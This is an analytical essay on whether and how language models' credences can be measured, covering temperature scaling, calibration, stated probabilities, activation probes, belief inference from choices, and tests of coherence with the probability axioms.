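*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether language models' confidence responds to evidence as credences should. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were given questions with different kinds of evidence, and their confidence was measured by asking for a number, by sampling and from token probabilities. Helpful, true evidence raised confidence under all three methods. But on science questions, an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71, though it should have made no difference. Misleading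 passages had no consistent effect on confidence, but this is hard to interpret because a misled model may also change its answer, and its confidence before and after would then concern different propositions. The results give some support to the idea that these numbers behave like credences. However, both models are post-trained, so the results don't show whether the same is true of a base model.

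### What calibration adds

All this supports Keeling and Street's conclusion that using the training temperature removes a distortion but does not link the output probabilities to credences. We still need another way to establish that link.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering directly at T = 1 are calibrated over answer classes. This is the best candidate for a positive link, since it shows that forecasts of text can also be good forecasts of truth, at least on trivia and maths questions. It also counts against applying Wagner and Abend's argument to base models, because even when answering questions, these models spread their answers roughly in proportion to each answer's chance of being right, rather than always giving their best guess.

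Adding up the probabilities of each answer's different wordings also deals with synonyms of "Yes", and sampling whole answers to open questions reduces the need to interpret a single "Probably". But adding up answer wordings doesn't deal with paraphrased questions. Two ways of phrasing questions could each give calibrated probabilities over thousands of questions and still give different probabilities for the question about *Fight Club*.

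Calibration is also an average, so a calibrated model can still give myths a high probability. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer 0.80 on each of a hundred questions and is right on 80 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, even if the other 20 answers are all popular misconceptions. If nothing in the model distinguishes the misconceptions from the facts, 0.80 is a reasonable credence for each answer, as it would be for a person who had heard all hundred from the same fairly reliable friend. But if the model gives those 20 answers a probability of only 0.03 when the questions appear in a textbook, it has information that distinguishes them from the facts, and the 0.80 is a prediction of what ordinary writers would say.

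Statistical methods may provide a better link. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats a model's possible responses as observations and compares them with a reference probability, calculated from a stated prior and likelihood. Such a mapping could turn output probabilities at T = 1 into good probabilities about the world. But the reference probabilities come from the researcher, so the result, like that of a fitted temperature, could be accurate without matching the model's credences.

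On questions like those tested, calibration therefore gives users a good reason to rely on a base model's most common answer about as much as its share of samples at T = 1 suggests. Calibration is weaker evidence about the model's own credences, because a system that had learned only how often writers give each answer would be just as well calibrated wherever the share of writers who give the most common answer matches how often such answers are right.

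## Can credences be found without choosing a temperature?

Reading credences from output probabilities requires a temperature and a bridge principle. Researchers also look for credences in the numbers a model states, its internal activations and its choices. One could instead give up the numbers and keep only the order of confidence. None of these methods involves dividing logits by T, but those that produce numbers still need some other way to decide what counts as 70% confidence rather than 85%.

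### Asking the model

When a model outputs its credence as a number, temperature affects only which number it samples. An answer of "75%" means three chances in four at any temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model outputs "95%" with probability 0.6, "80%" with 0.3 and "50%" with 0.1, each as a single token. Its average report is 0.86 at T = 1, 0.91 at T = 0.5 and 0.81 at T = 2, and the most likely report is 95% at all three. The probability of a "Yes" that leads by 2 logits varies much more, from 0.73 at T = 2 to 0.98 at T = 0.5.

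Keeling and Street object that even if a model has a credence, whether a particular report matches it depends on chance. They consider asking the same question 100 times. If "95%" is the most common reply and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, it seems plausible that the credence is about 95%. A person might also report the same credence with slightly different numbers on different occasions. But repetition doesn't address their other worry, that models learn to imitate human language through processes very different from those that produce it in people. A model might say "95%" because people usually say that in such conversations, regardless of its own state.

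Temperature has more influence when the model reasons before it answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then sampled five stated probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation within a case depended on which passage preceded the answer. The stated probabilities can therefore vary because the model reached different conclusions on different runs, not because it reported one opinion inexactly.

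A model's reports also need to be checked against its behavior, and its stated reasons match its behavior only partly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software tools with four graded qualities, such as safety and durability. A formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted its new ones 80% of the time. But the quality the model named as most important counted most in the formula only 61% of the time. Stated confidence may be more reliable than stated reasons, but we would have to compare it with the model's behavior to find out.

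### Reading activations

For a fixed input, the software computes a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, before it divides the logits by T. A credence read from the activations would therefore be the same at every temperature. (If the model writes out its reasoning first, the sampled words become part of the input and temperature matters again.)

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. Researchers feed the model many statements known to be true or false, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict from those activations alone whether a statement is true. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

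A probe can perform poorly even when the model contains the information the probe is meant to find. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, reached only 32% accuracy with DeepSeek-R1 on a multiple-choice test. An attention probe, which can combine information from many tokens, reached 88%. It reached only 28% when the researchers trained it on random labels, so its higher accuracy came from information already in the model.

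Linear probes also have a scale problem, because they produce scores rather than probabilities. Converting a score s into a probability requires a formula such as 1 / (1 + exp(−ks)), where k works like an inverse temperature. A score of 2 becomes 0.88 if k is 1 and 0.73 if k is 0.5.

Researchers choose k to fit labelled statements. For example, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad trained probes on 12 post-trained models to sort statements into true, false and neither (statements about invented cities, drugs and words) in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026). They used about a fifth of the statements to fit the conversion from raw scores to probabilities, and they warn that this conversion doesn't show that the results are the model's own credences. Choosing k this way would also hide any general overconfidence in the model, as fitting a temperature would.

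A probe may also pick up something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded state to be right on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. If the state is a credence, it should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. But in any usable dataset, many other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

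Coherence is meant to rule out such failures. The decoded beliefs should be consistent, obey the probability axioms if they come in degrees, cover combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state when producing output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations. For example, if they push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

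Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and probes found a direction that worked across subjects only when trained on varied data.

These conditions don't remove the need to choose k. Judging accuracy by a strictly proper rule means choosing k to fit the researcher's answer key. Uniformity could be a real test of the scale, because one k should then work for every subject. But Dies and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each of their three subjects.

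### Inferring credences from choices

The traditional way to measure a person's credences is to see which bets she accepts. Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states that, together with desires, cause her choices. Behaviourists hold that credences are constructs derived from her choices, which needn't correspond to anything in her head. Keeling and Street take researchers to mean credences in the mentalist sense, since a summary of choices couldn't explain how a model works.

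The behaviourist view seems to avoid the problem of scale. Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, she maximises expected utility relative to exactly one credence function. But Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this method works for language models, which can't collect their winnings and may not care about money.

Smolin and Wilder set this worry aside and asked whether a single hidden number per case could predict what a model says and chooses. They used three domains with 500 cases in each:

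- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, judging from a transcript
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

At T = 1, nine models each gave 16 outputs per case: a numerical probability, two answers on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model was told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise, and asked whether to screen if a missed case was four times as bad as a needless test. Anyone who maximises expected value should switch from no to yes at 20% in all three.

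Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a degree of belief z in each case, and that the chance of its taking a given action (a = 1) is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + b · logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), not a token's raw score. The positive number b sets how sharply the choice depends on z, and α sets how readily the model acts. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/b. For example, if b is 2 and α is 2.77, this happens at z = 0.20, and at z = 0.30 the model acts about 75% of the time.

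They estimated α and b for each decision on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, so the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation (R²). Weaker models scored much lower on both measures, and their choices followed z only loosely. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

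The decisions alone don't determine the scale of z. If we double every logit(z) and halve b, the equation gives the same probability for every choice, but a belief of 0.70 becomes 0.845, just as it would if the temperature were lowered from 1 to 0.5. So b works like an inverse temperature. We could also add a constant to every logit(z) and adjust α to compensate, so the decisions don't even determine which beliefs are above 50%. Smolin and Wilder fix both the scale and the constant by assuming that the model's stated probability equals z on average, so the scale of the inferred beliefs comes from the model's own reports.

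For the best models, using the stated probability as the credence looks reasonable. It alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other outputs. This shows that the reports carry the right information, but they could still be on the wrong scale, since a model that always doubled its log odds before reporting them would do just as well.

The instructed thresholds offer a separate check on the scale. If a model follows an instruction to act at 20%, the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not must be 0.20, and the other instructions provide further points at 5%, 10% and 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points, measured on the scale of its stated probabilities, were close to these values. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off. Weaker models also tended to require a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision,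 so different framings would give them different scales. (A dislike of risk could also explain this.)

Temperature has little effect on these switching points. If a model chose by writing a single token, changing the temperature would divide both α and b by T, so −α/b would stay the same and a choice that was 50–50 at one temperature would be 50–50 at all others. This may be only approximately true for the models in the study, because they reasoned before choosing.

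None of this would satisfy a mentalist. A formula for kidney risk, with a suitable cut-off for each decision, would easily pass the same test, and we have no more reason to attribute beliefs to it than to the loan formula. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, Wilder claims only that attributing beliefs to a system is productive if its behaviour is coherent enough to support predictions.

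### Keeping only the order

Someone who would rather get a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein mention this as a standard test for people, and it doesn't require assigning numbers. Some philosophers regard such comparative confidence as basic and numerical credences as a convenient way to represent it. On this view, we could say that a model is more confident in one answer than another without saying whether its credence in the first is 0.73 or 0.98.

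Ranking answers by probability is enough to pick the most likely answer, or to send the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a human expert. It isn't enough to decide whether to spend $1 checking an answer when a mistake would cost $10, because that depends on whether the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A ranking also can't show whether a model is calibrated or overconfident, since both require comparing a number with a frequency.

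The order of a model's credences can also depend on the temperature. For two yes-or-no questions, the one where "Yes" has the larger lead over "No" gets the higher probability of "Yes" at any temperature. But the order can change when questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives the three answers to one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. On another question, it gives 0.45 to the most probable answer and 0.05 to each of eleven others. The first question's top answer has the higher probability at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 it has 0.51 and the second question's top answer has 0.88. Answers to the same question can also change order if they have several wordings, as in the Paris and Rome example.

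Still, some evidence suggests that order is easier to measure than scale. Dies and colleagues scored how well a model's support for a claim holds up when they pair the claim with others that the model doesn't reject. Two ways of estimating these scores ranked the claims similarly for every model and subject, but gave substantially different scores.

A detailed enough ranking of claims by a model's confidence can be turned into numerical credences without a temperature or an answer key. Suppose a model treats 100 lottery tickets as equally likely to win. If it is more confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* than that one of the first 70 tickets will win, but less confident than that one of the first 71 will, its credence on the usual scale is between 0.70 and 0.71.

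This works only if some set of probabilities matches all the comparisons. Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions for such comparisons, including that if R is incompatible with both P and Q, then P should be more likely than Q exactly when "P or R" is more likely than "Q or R". In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that comparisons can meet his conditions and still match no set of probabilities, so deriving probabilities from comparisons requires stronger conditions. Whether language models meet even de Finetti's conditions is an empirical question.

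### Do models obey the probability axioms?

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this with 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they obtained both from its first token and by asking for a number.

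| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of a pair's total from 1 | Pairs with "No" to both | Pairs with "Yes" to both | Average total for the three labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, stated number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 | 1.03 |

No temperature can repair the 196 pairs in which Qwen's first token favoured "No" both times, because both probabilities of "Yes" stay below 0.5.

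The totals for the three labels do depend on temperature. If a model gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three such questions at T = 1, they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 they would be 0.5, 0.16 and 0.06, a total of about 0.71, and at T = 2 the total would be 1.23. For an otherwise coherent model, the axioms could therefore be used to choose a temperature without an answer key. Qwen's first-token total also averages 0.71, but overly large logits can't be its only problem, because the probabilities of each statement and its negation would then still add up to 1, and they often don't.

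Keeping only the order of a model's probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the order itself can be inconsistent. A text can have only one label, so a model should never be more confident that the label is X than that it is not Y. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of comparisons, and Qwen's first-token probabilities did so in 14.5%. Since these were all yes-or-no questions, changing the temperature wouldn't correct the order.

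Other results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. Dies and colleagues found that at most 0.21% of the pairs of claims they tested were exactly coherent, but making a pair coherent typically required changing each probability by only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject.

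Incoherence affects each method differently. If stated numbers break the probability axioms, they can't all accurately report one coherent set of credences. A probe with incoherent output fails one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, though the error may be in the probe rather than the model. Savage's proof doesn't apply to incoherent choices, but an approximate belief like Smolin and Wilder's z may still predict them. If the order is inconsistent, comparisons with lottery tickets may give different credences depending on how the researcher words the claim.

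These failures don't show that models lack credences, since people's judgements break the axioms too. Li and colleagues also attribute part of the incoherence to how researchers extract the probabilities, because Qwen's first-token and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions. But incoherence limits how precise a credence can be. If a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.29, there is little point in asking whether its credence is 0.73 or 0.88.
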